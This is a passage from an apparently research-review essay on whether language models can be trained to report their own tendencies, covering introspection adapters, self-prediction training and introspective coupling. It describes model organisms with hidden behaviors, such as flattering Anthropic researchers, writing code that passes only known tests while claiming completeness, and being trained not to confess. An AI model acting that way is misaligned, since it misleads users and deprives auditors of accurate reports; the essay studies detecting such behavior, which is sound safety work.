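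Kutsyk and Zieliński asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers described the target behavior. The average hit rate was .66 with SAR and .39 with an introspection adapter. Claims about other behaviors made up 29% of all answers with SAR and 59% with the introspection adapter.

The introspection adapter's results were erratic. It scored 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases and 0 for one that switches to French entirely. Its two perfect scores were on behaviors that may have been in its training data, though the researchers could not confirm this. When they trained the French-phrase behavior into the model again with different fine-tuning settings, the adapter's score fell to 0.10. These results are for a 14-billion-parameter model, and introspection adapters work better on larger ones.

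On the model trained to give false trivia answers, a judge model classified 420 of SAR's 500 answers as correct descriptions of the broad behavior, such as a tendency to say untrue things. It classified none of the introspection adapter's answers that way. SAR produced nine times as many broad descriptions as the introspection adapter on the recipe model, but only 13 to the adapter's 37 on the German cities model.

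Human raters accepted only about 30% of the descriptions that the judge had called broad. At that rate, about 126 of the 420 would remain, and the introspection adapter would still have none.

A broad description may also only summarize the data. Someone who read a thousand false trivia answers would probably conclude that the model "says false things" without knowing whether it does so in other contexts. SAR uses activations from the same data, so it could produce the same summary.

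Kutsyk and Zieliński have some evidence that the reports reflect more than the data. They trained SAR adapters for the French-switching model at five stages of its fine-tuning. Hit rates were at most .08 while the model had barely learned to switch languages, and rose above .50 once it switched reliably. But this check covered a narrow behavior. A better test for broad behaviors would compare two models trained on the same false answers, only one of which had begun giving false answers to other questions.

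In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied 213 fine-tuned adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had made for their own purposes and shared on Hugging Face. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and a judge model scored how far it complied, from 1 to 5. The right answer for each category was the change from the original model's average score, so here it came entirely from measurement.

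The team trained introspection adapters on most of these models and nine of the categories. The table shows how often the adapters correctly reported whether a new model had become safer, riskier or neither in the other four categories.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model, without an introspection adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
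| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Adapter that processes the effect of fine-tuning separately | 56.3% | 51.9% |
| Outside classifier that reads the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |

Without report training, the models did worse than random guessing among the three answers. The standard adapter helped a lot, but it still did worse than always guessing the same answer. Both adapters beat that constant guess on a score that weights the three answers equally, so they had learned something about individual models. The test set was small, with roughly a tenth of the 213 models.

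The outside classifier is a useful comparison because its answers are not self-reports. It did about as well as the standard adapter here and better than both adapters on new categories for models they had already seen. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that accuracy on this task alone does not establish a practical advantage for self-reports. Their adapters also improved written descriptions of how a model had changed, which a classifier cannot produce.

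This experiment does not test whether training on planted behaviors transfers to unplanned ones, because the adapters trained on measured side effects from the start. It shows that researchers can train self-reports without planting any behaviors, as long as they have the resources to measure the side effects.

### Behaviors that were there first

Unlike these side effects, a native disposition is already in the starting model. One experiment in *Introspection Adapters* imitates this by replacing ordinary Llama as the starting model with an AuditBench model that has a hidden behavior. The researchers made new versions of the AuditBench model, each with an additional behavior that was either a harmful role or a backdoor. They trained an introspection adapter to report the additional behaviors, then attached it to the AuditBench model without any of those behaviors. The training answers never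 described the hidden behavior.

They did this for two hidden behaviors. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else. The other, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that worked only for the known test cases and presented it as a complete solution. Both models had learned their behavior from demonstrations, and neither had ever admitted to it under direct or adversarial questioning.

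With the adapter, the models described their hidden behaviors in 8% and 10% of answers. The rates were 22% and 26% in the usual arrangement, where the researchers trained the adapter on ordinary Llama and added the behavior later. Having the behavior in the starting model cut the average rate by a little over 60%, but the rate stayed above the 0% seen without an adapter.

The 8% and 10% results are worth taking seriously. Every version used to train the adapter had presumably kept the hidden behavior, but the correct answer always named something else, so the adapter could easily have learned to ignore whatever the versions had in common. The researchers had thought this likely. The models had also been trained not to confess, which makes this test harder than one on a native disposition that nobody taught the model to hide. Finally, the adapter's training used only two categories of behavior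 and skipped the preference stage, so a better-trained adapter might do better.

A low rate can still be useful to an auditor who asks many questions. If each answer has an 8% chance of describing the behavior, and the answers are independent, an auditor who asks 30 questions will get at least one correct description about 92% of the time.

An auditor of a real model would have trouble recognizing the correct answers, because they would be few and mixed with many false ones. A false claim that came up in 20% of answers would look more credible than a true one that came up in 8%. One remedy would be to attach the adapter to several models and discount any claim that they all make. But this would also discard true reports about dispositions that the models share, and many native dispositions are probably shared.

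The 0% comparison also doesn't account for lucky matches. It comes from the same models without the adapter, but the adapter makes a model produce many claims about itself, and some could match the hidden behavior by chance. A stricter comparison would attach a similar adapter to a model that lacks the behavior and count the matches. Chance is unlikely to explain a report of special treatment for Anthropic's researchers, but it could more easily explain a vague report of misleading code, because the grading accepted any description of the same general behavior.

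More importantly, these behaviors were still planted. The researchers instilled them before report training, but still used a few thousand examples written to teach each one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make a behavior easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely. The result is therefore encouraging for reports of behaviors that predate report training, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can report a tendency that emerged gradually from pretraining and ordinary post-training. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the researchers tested only two behaviors.

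The researchers also attached an adapter to ordinary Llama, the starting model, which directly tests native dispositions. The conference abstract of *Introspection Adapters* says the method produces faithful introspection in this model. The more cautious full version mentions "some generalization" to the starting model and acknowledges that many of the reported behaviors were invented from the adapter's training examples. It also leaves open whether the method produces introspection in the strict sense, with privileged access.

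Some claims that look invented could be true. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks from their models, so an investigator that correctly identifies one gets no credit for it. Some reports that Kutsyk and Zieliński counted as false could also be true, since they compared each answer only with the behavior they were looking for. A model's claim that it mentions tidal pools in every conversation is easy to dismiss, but if ordinary Llama reported that it agrees with users too readily, checking the report would require measuring how often it does.

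One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's eight models comes close to having a planted but realistic disposition. They fine-tuned it on 3,300 ordinary answers written by people, with no planted behavior, and this only strengthened its existing tendency to answer thoroughly. Without any adapter, the model mentioned this tendency in response to 55% of the questions. SAR raised this to 72%, but the introspection adapter lowered it to 36%, and most of the other answers given with that adapter described quirks the model had not been trained to have. Any assistant might call itself thorough, so the 55% is not good evidence of self-knowledge. But in this case, training to report planted behaviors made the model less likely to mention an ordinary one.

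## Why might an instilled tendency be easier to report than a native one?

In *Introspection Adapters*, models reported a hidden behavior less than half as often when it was already in the starting model as when the researchers had added it later. How well a model reports a tendency therefore depends on more than the tendency's content. At least five other differences between instilled and native tendencies might matter, and they have different implications for report training. For example, learning to notice the marks of fine-tuning does not help a model report its native tendencies, but learning to set aside a stock description of itself might help a lot.

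### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually instill a tendency by narrow fine-tuning, or training on many examples of one kind. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 samples of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, the top words for a model trained to love cats included "cat," "tiger" and "kitty." When they amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about "a cozy cat coffee."

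The team tested 33 fine-tuned models in this way. An agent that saw the results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can fit the examples slightly better by keeping cake-related activity on all the time. When they replaced this activity with the original model's, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. The same method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

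A concept that is always active is also active when someone asks the model about itself, so it may appear in the answer. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) calls this problem salience. Slocum had planted false facts in models and found that the models brought up those facts in barely related conversations. After he mixed generic documents into the training data, the models still treated the facts as true but seemed less prone to bring them up.

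Instilled and native tendencies may not differ sharply. Cloud and Slocum point out that companies' post-training is probably much narrower than pretraining, so some native tendencies could leave traces too. They also suspect that what a model learns from narrow data is fragile and carries over poorly to related tasks, which would make an instilled tendency harder to report.

If narrow training makes planted behaviors readable, more natural training should make them harder to detect. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* on 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as favoring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. In the most realistic of their seven training methods, they worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original post-training and reran that stage. They tuned the training so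 that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then searched for it with activation oracles and other interpretability tools.

The realistic versions were usually among the hardest to read. Oracles identified the quirk only 16% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, compared with 41% for models trained directly. Adding an equal amount of unrelated training data had worked for Minder and colleagues, but here it lowered the oracles' accuracy in only two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others.

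In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalyzed 19 of these models and found that a simple tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of .76). This contrary evidence suggests that a model that stays close to its original could be easier to read. All 19 models have about a billion parameters, so it would be rash to extend this result to commercial assistants.

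These studies also measure what researchers can detect with tools, and Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model with its original. A model answering a question about itself can't make that comparison because it has no copy of its original. The chat-only agent's 39% suggests that the trace often doesn't show up in conversation.

A constant trace also can't explain the most detailed self-reports. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' study described 500 separate weights for 100 characters. A trace that is the same for every prompt might reveal that the training was about shopping, but not how much Jason Bourne dislikes noise. For simpler tendencies, researchers could take models that had the same quirk instilled in different ways and ask them to describe themselves. If the realistic versions described themselves as well as the narrowly trained ones, traces would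 not be the explanation. This test would need larger models than these, since very small ones may not be able to describe themselves at all.

### One direction for doing and describing

Fine-tuning may also tie a behavior to its description. Researchers can push a model toward a behavior by adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning on Betley and colleagues' risky and safe choices does nearly the same thing.

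Researchers trained an adapter on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 points, half in a training example and half in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions almost all lay along the same line. The adapter could have responded differently to different texts, but it had learned to push the model toward risk or caution regardless of the text. For the cautious version, the words closest to this direction included "cautious," "lowering" and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet."

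The team then trained a steering vector from scratch, using only examples of choices. The vector also changed how the model described its attitude to risk. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the original model already has a representation of risk that it uses for many purposes, including choosing and describing, and that fine-tuning only has to strengthen it.

Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code and the codeword game, using the smallest possible adapter. An adapter of rank 1 adds the product of two vectors, $b$ and $a$, to a layer's weight matrix $W$. With $\alpha$ as a fixed scale, the layer's output for an input $x$ becomes

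$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

The term in parentheses is a single number, so the input changes only how far the adapter pushes the output along $b$. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Codeword "ring" | Codeword "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on all layers | 1.00 | .82 | .72 | .68 |
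| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | .85 | .66 | .56 |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | .76 | .64 | .53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | .87 | .66 | .61 |

One direction was enough for risk and code, and nearly enough for the game, but the directions for different behaviors had little in common. In a Qwen model trained separately on risk and on code, the cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was between −.27 and .19, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. This fits how poorly directions from one domain worked in the other.

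The researchers also removed the code direction from the risk vectors, and the model still described its risk-taking correctly at least 92% of the time. This adds little to the first result, because the removal hardly changed the vectors. With a similarity of −.27, they kept $\sqrt{1 - 0.27^2} \approx 96\%$ of their length.

Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to a domain, but perhaps only the planted concept is specific. There is no reason pushing a model toward risk should help it describe its code. The model could still have one general mechanism for describing whichever concept is active, and this experiment would not have found it. Lindsey takes the steering results as a sign that awareness of tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. Those results also fit causal bypassing, since one vector could produce both the gamble and the word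 "risky."

When researchers steer a model without first instilling a tendency, they often change its behavior or its self-reports but not both. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares steering directions from several sources. Directions based on descriptions of a disposition changed models' self-reports in 31 of 40 tests but did not change their behavior. Those based on the models' own choices changed their behavior but barely affected their self-reports. Only directions based on task instructions reliably changed both. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) found a similar split for traits such as narcissism, where one kind of steering raised self-reported traits without measurably changing behavior.

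Of these directions, the ones based on models' own choices are closest to a native tendency, and they are the ones that left self-reports nearly unchanged. If that holds more widely, training on hundreds of one-sided choices creates a link between behavior and self-description that native tendencies often lack. A native tendency whose direction reliably changed both behavior and self-description would be evidence against this.

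### No reference point for the ordinary

Auditors often ask a model what is unusual about it. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious comparison is with the model it started from. A native tendency was already present in that model, so this comparison would not reveal it. A model that has always added a disclaimer to every answer has no reason to call this unusual unless it knows that other models don't do it.

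A default may also look different inside the network. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts the traits of two open models by whether steering can strengthen them. All ten undesirable traits could be strengthened, but the nine traits related to acting as an agent were already so prominent that the paper calls them "a default, not a dormant direction waiting to be activated." If a self-report depends on noticing extra activity, the model would have nothing to notice in the case of a default. However, the sorting depends partly on how strongly a model shows a trait before steering, and a trait near its maximum has little room to increase.

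There is some evidence that models represent their default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that the usual assistant persona is a character that a model can drift away from. If so, a model might be able to compare that character with the many others it learned in pretraining.

Asking a model how often it does something, instead of what is unusual about it, also avoids the problem because the answer requires no comparison with another model. Blandfort and Pawar asked for such rates, but the answers barely predicted behavior, so the lack of a reference point can't be the whole explanation.

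A more direct test would train a native tendency out of a model and then back in. Researchers could train a model that often gives in to objections until it rarely does, then train it to give in at the original rate again. If the retrained model reported the tendency better than the original model did, that would suggest a tendency is easier to report when it is a change from the model's earlier behavior. The retraining would need varied data, because otherwise any improvement might come from traces left by narrow training.

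### A rate that the network may never compute

Another possible difference, still only a hypothesis, is that a model's network may not represent anywhere how often the model shows a native tendency. A model produces each token in one pass through its network. When a user objects to an answer, for example, that computation must determine whether the model starts to back down. The model's overall rate of backing down is an average over thousands of such computations, and none of them requires calculating that average.

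A model could still estimate the rate by imagining a situation and considering what it would do. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how much its behavior varies between situations. Suppose its probability of backing down averages 45% across situations, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If it imagines one typical situation and reports its probability of backing down there, the error will usually be around 30 points. Averaging over $k$ situations reduces the error to $30/\sqrt{k}$, or 10 points for nine situations.

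Many instilled tendencies vary much less. If a model picks the gamble with an average probability $m$ of .98, its standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{m(1-m)} = .14$, so one imagined choice predicts the rest well. That may be why such models can easily give single-word answers such as "bold". Yet GPT-4o's self-ratings for risk were poor even when it almost always gambled, so consistent behavior does not guarantee an accurate self-rating.

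Blandfort and Pawar's results partly fit the hypothesis. Reading the exact test items instead of having to imagine situations improved the models' predictions, but it may only have helped them reason about assistants in general.

Plunkett and colleagues' results need not contradict this hypothesis, even though a preference for quiet hotels also shows up only over many choices. The model needs something like that preference every time it compares two hotels, but it never needs its rate of backing down, which is a by-product. To test the hypothesis, researchers could have a model write out twenty situations, decide what it would do in each, and only then report how often it backs down. If the hypothesis is right, its estimate should improve by more than another model's estimate of the same rate.

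### Competition from learned self-descriptions

A model trained to prefer noisy condos can report that preference without interference, except perhaps from common sense. If it natively tends to flatter users, an accurate report has to compete with everything the model has learned to say about itself, including stock phrases from post-training.

A model's reports can keep following common sense long after training has changed its choices. In the largest Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues trained, reports lagged far behind choices. In the team's Gemma 4 models, by contrast, reports either improved along with choices or stayed inaccurate.

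Competition could also explain why, in some of the models Vaugrante and colleagues studied, retraining restored self-ratings more than behavior. A familiar self-description may return more easily than the behavior it describes.

A learned description can also be accurate, so competition from it makes self-reports less accurate only where it differs from the model's behavior. Models should therefore report least accurately on tendencies that developers want them to disown, such as lying under pressure, and more accurately on trivial ones that nobody has written about, such as favoring certain names in stories. A study could check this by comparing the two kinds of tendency, matched for how strongly models show them.

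### The case for transfer

None of these differences rules out transfer. To describe a planted preference, a model must be able to put what drives its choices into words. If it uses the same mechanism for every tendency, practice on planted ones should also improve its reports of native ones. Plunkett and colleagues' models improved on characters they had never trained on, as we would expect if the mechanism were shared.

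One argument for common machinery is that report training needs to change very little. In one experiment, *Introspection Adapters* replaced the whole adapter with a single fixed vector added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, and the rate of correct descriptions rose to 2.38 times the rate without it. The vector was the same for every fine-tuned version, so it couldn't contain information about what any particular version had learned. That information had to come from the model itself, though lucky matches could explain some of the gain.

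Atkinson and colleagues found where some of this machinery might be in the network. In their accurate reporters, built on Qwen3-32B, the adapter weights that mattered most for both choosing and reporting were in layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate reporters, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. Both groups seem to prepare their reports in the same place but store the preference in different places.

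The team checked this by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then testing the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full adapter's effect. This is stronger evidence than similar weights, because it shows that the same parts affect both tasks.

The experiment does not yet show that report training transfers, because these models had no report training. It shows that choosing and reporting can use some of the same weights, but not that training on reports causes this. Within a single model, reports were only slightly more likely to be accurate for characters whose choices and reports relied on more of the same weights (*r* = .20, with an interval from .01 to .38). Every preference was also in an adapter that the researchers could examine separately, whereas native preferences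 are spread through the model's original weights.

How much transfer to expect from planted to native tendencies depends on which obstacle matters most. Practice in setting aside a stock self-description might help a model report any tendency, while practice in reading the traces of narrow training would help only with planted ones. Practice cannot retrieve a rate that the network never computes, although a model might learn to estimate it by imagining more situations. Researchers could make report training a better test of transfer by planting tendencies in ways that leave little trace, such as having one model imitate another. A model that learned to report these tendencies could not be relying on the trace alone.

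## Can a model be trained directly on records of its own native behavior?

Researchers can measure what an ordinary model does and then fine-tune it to report the results, without planting any tendencies first. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report planted preferences and found that their reports of native preferences improved too, but training directly on native behavior doesn't depend on this transfer. The main difficulty is that fine-tuning can change the behavior the model is learning to report.

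### Predicting a property of the next answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, trained GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and two older OpenAI models on records of their own behavior. The task, which they called self-prediction, was to predict a property of the model's own response to a prompt. For example, a model given an unfinished sentence about the summits of "Mount" might continue with "Fuji." In a new conversation, the researchers quote the same prompt and ask what the second character of the model's response would be. The right answer is "u." They asked for a property because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the question and continue the quoted sentence. Other questions were whether the model would give an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

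Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on six datasets left out of training. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o and from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama.

A model could learn to predict its own behavior just by learning from the records what kind of answers it gives, as any reader of the records could. Binder and colleagues therefore introduced the cross-trained control, in which a second model trains on the same records about the first. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, compared with Llama's 48.5% for itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. Since each model had the advantage on its own behavior, the difference can't come from one of them being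 better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The self-trained models also became better at predicting how likely their answers were, even though the training examples gave only a model's most likely answer and never its probability. On a task about naming animals, training Llama on its own behavior reduced the error in its implied probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. When GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior instead, the error fell only to 21.3.

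This is some of the best evidence for privileged access, but it covers only simple properties of short answers. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect their own bias toward a user's opinion. The training also did not consistently improve their performance on tests of self-knowledge that were less similar to the training tasks. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally simulates the start of its answer and determines the property from that simulation. That would explain why properties of long answers are hard to predict, but such a simulation would not obviously help a model say how it tends to behave.

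### The moving target

Suppose a model gives in to 45% of unfounded objections, and researchers train it to say "45%" when asked how often it does so. The training changes the model's weights, and afterward it gives in to only 29%. Its answer is now wrong because it describes the model before training.

The researchers could measure again and train the original model to say "29%," but this different training may produce yet another rate. Write $r$ for the rate that the researchers teach the model to report and $b(r)$ for the rate at which the model gives in after that training. The report is accurate only if

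$$b(r) = r$$

Suppose $b(r) = 20 + 0.2r$, in percent. Teaching the model to report 45% produces a behavior rate of 29%, teaching it to report 29% produces 25.8%, and teaching it to report 25.8% produces about 25.2%. The process settles at 25%, where the report and the behavior agree. It would never settle if $b(r)$ changed by more than one point for each point of $r$.

Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Binder and colleagues had already noticed a small shift of this kind, so in the cross-trained control they trained the second model on records of the first model *after* its fine-tuning.

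They also found a hint that a model's self-reports can track changes in its behavior. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, even though it hadn't been trained to predict the new answers.

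### Training on measured rates

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether this kind of training could also teach a model about its general tendencies. They fine-tuned models from four families on records of the models' own answers to yes-or-no questions in 151 categories. The questions came from an Anthropic collection and did not overlap with the nine behavioral tests in the rest of the study.

Different models say yes to much the same questions, so a model could predict its own rate of agreement from general knowledge. The researchers therefore scored a different quantity, the gap between how often a model affirms a behavior when this takes a "yes" and how often it does so when this takes a "no." These gaps are nearly unrelated from one model to another. The researchers prepared three kinds of training data:

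- **Rates.** The model sees several questions of one kind and learns to state how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with yes, such as 83.
- **Deviations.** The model sees the same kind of examples and learns to state how far its rate differs from a typical model's, such as −17.
- **Properties.** The model sees a single prompt and learns to predict a feature of its response, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

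The next table shows how training on rates affected results on 40 held-out categories. The first three columns are correlations, with a noise ceiling of about .98.

| Model | Predicts its own gaps, before training | Predicts its own current gaps, after training | Predicts its earlier gaps, after training | Average change in its gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | .27 |
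| Gemma-4-31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | .05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | .12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | .04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own gaps. It is less clear whether their predictions describe their behavior before or after training. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes its earlier behavior, but according to the column labels in their table, its predictions fit its current behavior better. By those labels, only Qwen's predictions fit its earlier behavior better. Blandfort and Pawar also conclude that predictions come closer to the training records when behavior changes less. That holds for Gemma and Llama, but not for DeepSeek, whose behavior changed least and whose predictions fit the records worst.

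The gains hardly carried over to the nine behavioral tests. Averaged over the tests that the researchers could score, the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose from .03 to .07 for Gemma, from .06 to .08 for Llama and from .02 to .06 for DeepSeek, and it stayed at zero for Qwen. Some individual tests showed large changes in both directions. For Gemma, the correlation rose from 0 to .41 on demographic bias but fell from −.11 to −.34 on giving in to objections, where its self-reports became more misleading.

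Even the improvement on demographic bias overstates how much the self-reports improved. Training made Gemma behave more like other models, and the other models' average behavior, which involves no self-report, also became a better predictor of Gemma (by .12). Subtracting this change leaves a gain of .29 for Gemma and between .07 and .14 for the other three. Training on deviations raised Gemma's figure to .40 but did not help DeepSeek, which instead gained .15 on giving in to objections. These comparisons use the same development data the researchers used to choose their question settings, and each test has few conditions, so single results could easily be noise.

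The contrast was sharpest after training on properties, which improved models' predictions about single responses much more than it improved the match between their self-reports and their behavior. Llama's accuracy at predicting features of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and a smaller Qwen model's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. The average correlation between self-reports and behavior rose only from .18 to .19 for Llama and from .13 to .20 for the Qwen model. Gemma and DeepSeek showed the same pattern, with smaller gains on single responses.

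Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training at one level of abstraction improves reports only at that level. They hypothesize that information about the next response is already present in the network while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect it to an answer. They also hypothesize that there may be no single computation that represents a rate across situations, in which case training can at best make the model memorize which number goes with which kind of question. One could test this by training a simple classifier to read a model's rates from its activations. If the classifier succeeded, the activations would contain the information, and the model's difficulty would be putting it into words.

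### Explanations that follow the model

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result with a different kind of report. They trained models to say whether removing one part of a prompt, the cue, would change their response, and if so, to what. In the first task, the cue was a hint in an exam question, such as "Hint: A". In the second, the model judged the behavior of someone in a Reddit story, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. In the third, the model decided whether to refuse a request, and the cue described the user's role, such as fiction writer.

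The training labels came from running the original model, mainly Qwen3-8B, with and without each cue. Let $M_0$ be this original model, $M$ the model in training, $q$ a question about a cue and $e$ the correct explanation. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_M(e \mid q)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

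The first term rewards correct explanations. The second penalizes behavioral drift by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$. This penalty is zero only if the probabilities are identical, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

The penalty reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. Late in training on the exam task, the model trained with the penalty still gave the original answers, both with and without the hint, on about 86% of questions. When the penalty was removed, this fell to about 54%.

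The remaining drift lets researchers test which model the explanations describe. Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B either way. The training label would be that removing the hint changes the answer to B, but the correct explanation for the trained model is that removing it changes nothing.

When the correct explanation differed between the two models, the trained model's explanation matched its current behavior 79% of the time on the exam task, 82% on the Reddit task and 63% on the refusal task. This is surprising because every training label described the original model. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling. The overall difference was smaller because the same explanation was usually correct for both models. On the exam task, about 88% of explanations were correct for the current model and 78.5% for the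 original. Without training, only 14% to 18% of Qwen's explanations were correct across the three tasks.

When the researchers removed the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the current one. They think coupling depends on whether the labels stay mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they generated new labels at every training step and made a fixed share of them correct for the current model. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were correct. At 60% or less, the model failed to learn to explain either version of itself.

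This explanation must be incomplete. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen's behavior did not move toward Llama's, and its explanations still fitted its own current behavior best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Perhaps random errors do more damage than another model's consistent ones. The researchers also report contrary evidence from varying the learning rate.

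The researchers tested whether explaining and answering share any internal mechanisms by using activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. They paired exam questions that contained the same hint, choosing pairs in which removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They then copied activations between the two, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. Across positions, the two effects correlated at .89, compared with .53 in the model trained without the penalty.

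This makes causal bypassing less likely, because a separately stored self-description should not change whenever the answer does. But some correlation is expected, because the question about the hint contains the whole exam question, so the network processes the same text in both cases. The .53 gives a rough idea of how much correlation can occur without coupling.

A simpler explanation would be that training had made the model's behavior easier to predict. Guo and colleagues checked this by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the trained model itself. This resembles a cross-trained control, except that the copy started as the same model, which should have made it particularly good at explaining the trained model's behavior.

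The model's explanations also tracked changes in its behavior caused by other training. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues mixed in nonsense questions with fixed answers but no explanations. The model then correctly explained 90.5% of its answers to these questions, while a model without the nonsense training performed at chance. Explanations also continued to match behavior when the researchers mixed in real chatbot conversations or the kind of warm, empathetic replies that make models more sycophantic. If this holds more widely, developers could run report training alongside ordinary post-training without collecting new labels each time the model changes.

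Each model trained on a single task with a single kind of cue, so the experiments don't show whether a model that learns to explain the effect of hints can also explain why it refuses. The method also needs behavior that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can score well by always answering that nothing would change.

### From planted cues to natural behavior

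Success with cues may not carry over to other influences. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to reveal such influences in the reasoning they write before answering. A second model, the simulator, reads this reasoning and predicts how the first model would answer an altered prompt. When the simulator is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to be more informative and trains on the new version.

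The training worked well with planted cues, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one answer. On logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of real cue effects after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to judge someone who ate their husband's last donut. Before training, it noted that the user thought the act was acceptable, then reached the same verdict on the grounds that the act was minor. After training, it first argued that the act was unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still deferred to the user, but it was more open about doing so.

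Hase and Potts also tried more general changes, such as asking which item is least common instead of most common. On these, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, compared with a 35-point gain for cues, but the two figures are on different scales. The 35-point gain is in a score that combines the share of real effects detected with the share of non-effects correctly identified, and this score is near zero for a simulator that misses almost every effect. The 2-point gain is in plain accuracy, which was already above 70%. Even allowing for this difference, the 2-point gain is weak. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved as well, so the gain there came from the model's answers becoming more consistent.

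The improvement varied even among cues. A large Qwen model's combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that recommend an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that mark an answer as wrong. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on general changes.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to overcome this narrowness with more varied training data. Their CHIVE system had produced claims about how specific edits would change a model's natural behavior, each labeled by testing the edit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each example showed the model its own conversation, described an edit and asked a yes-or-no question about the edit's effect. Claude Opus had investigated the smaller model's behavior, so that model's training data might have contained some of Opus's insight, whereas the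 larger model had investigated itself.

Both models improved substantially on new claims about natural behavior, including claims from a prompt source they had not trained on. They also improved at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although their training did not target hints. Transfer from natural behavior to hints may be easier than the reverse because natural conversations contain many kinds of influence, including users' opinions and suggestions, whereas training on a few cues teaches a model little about anything else.

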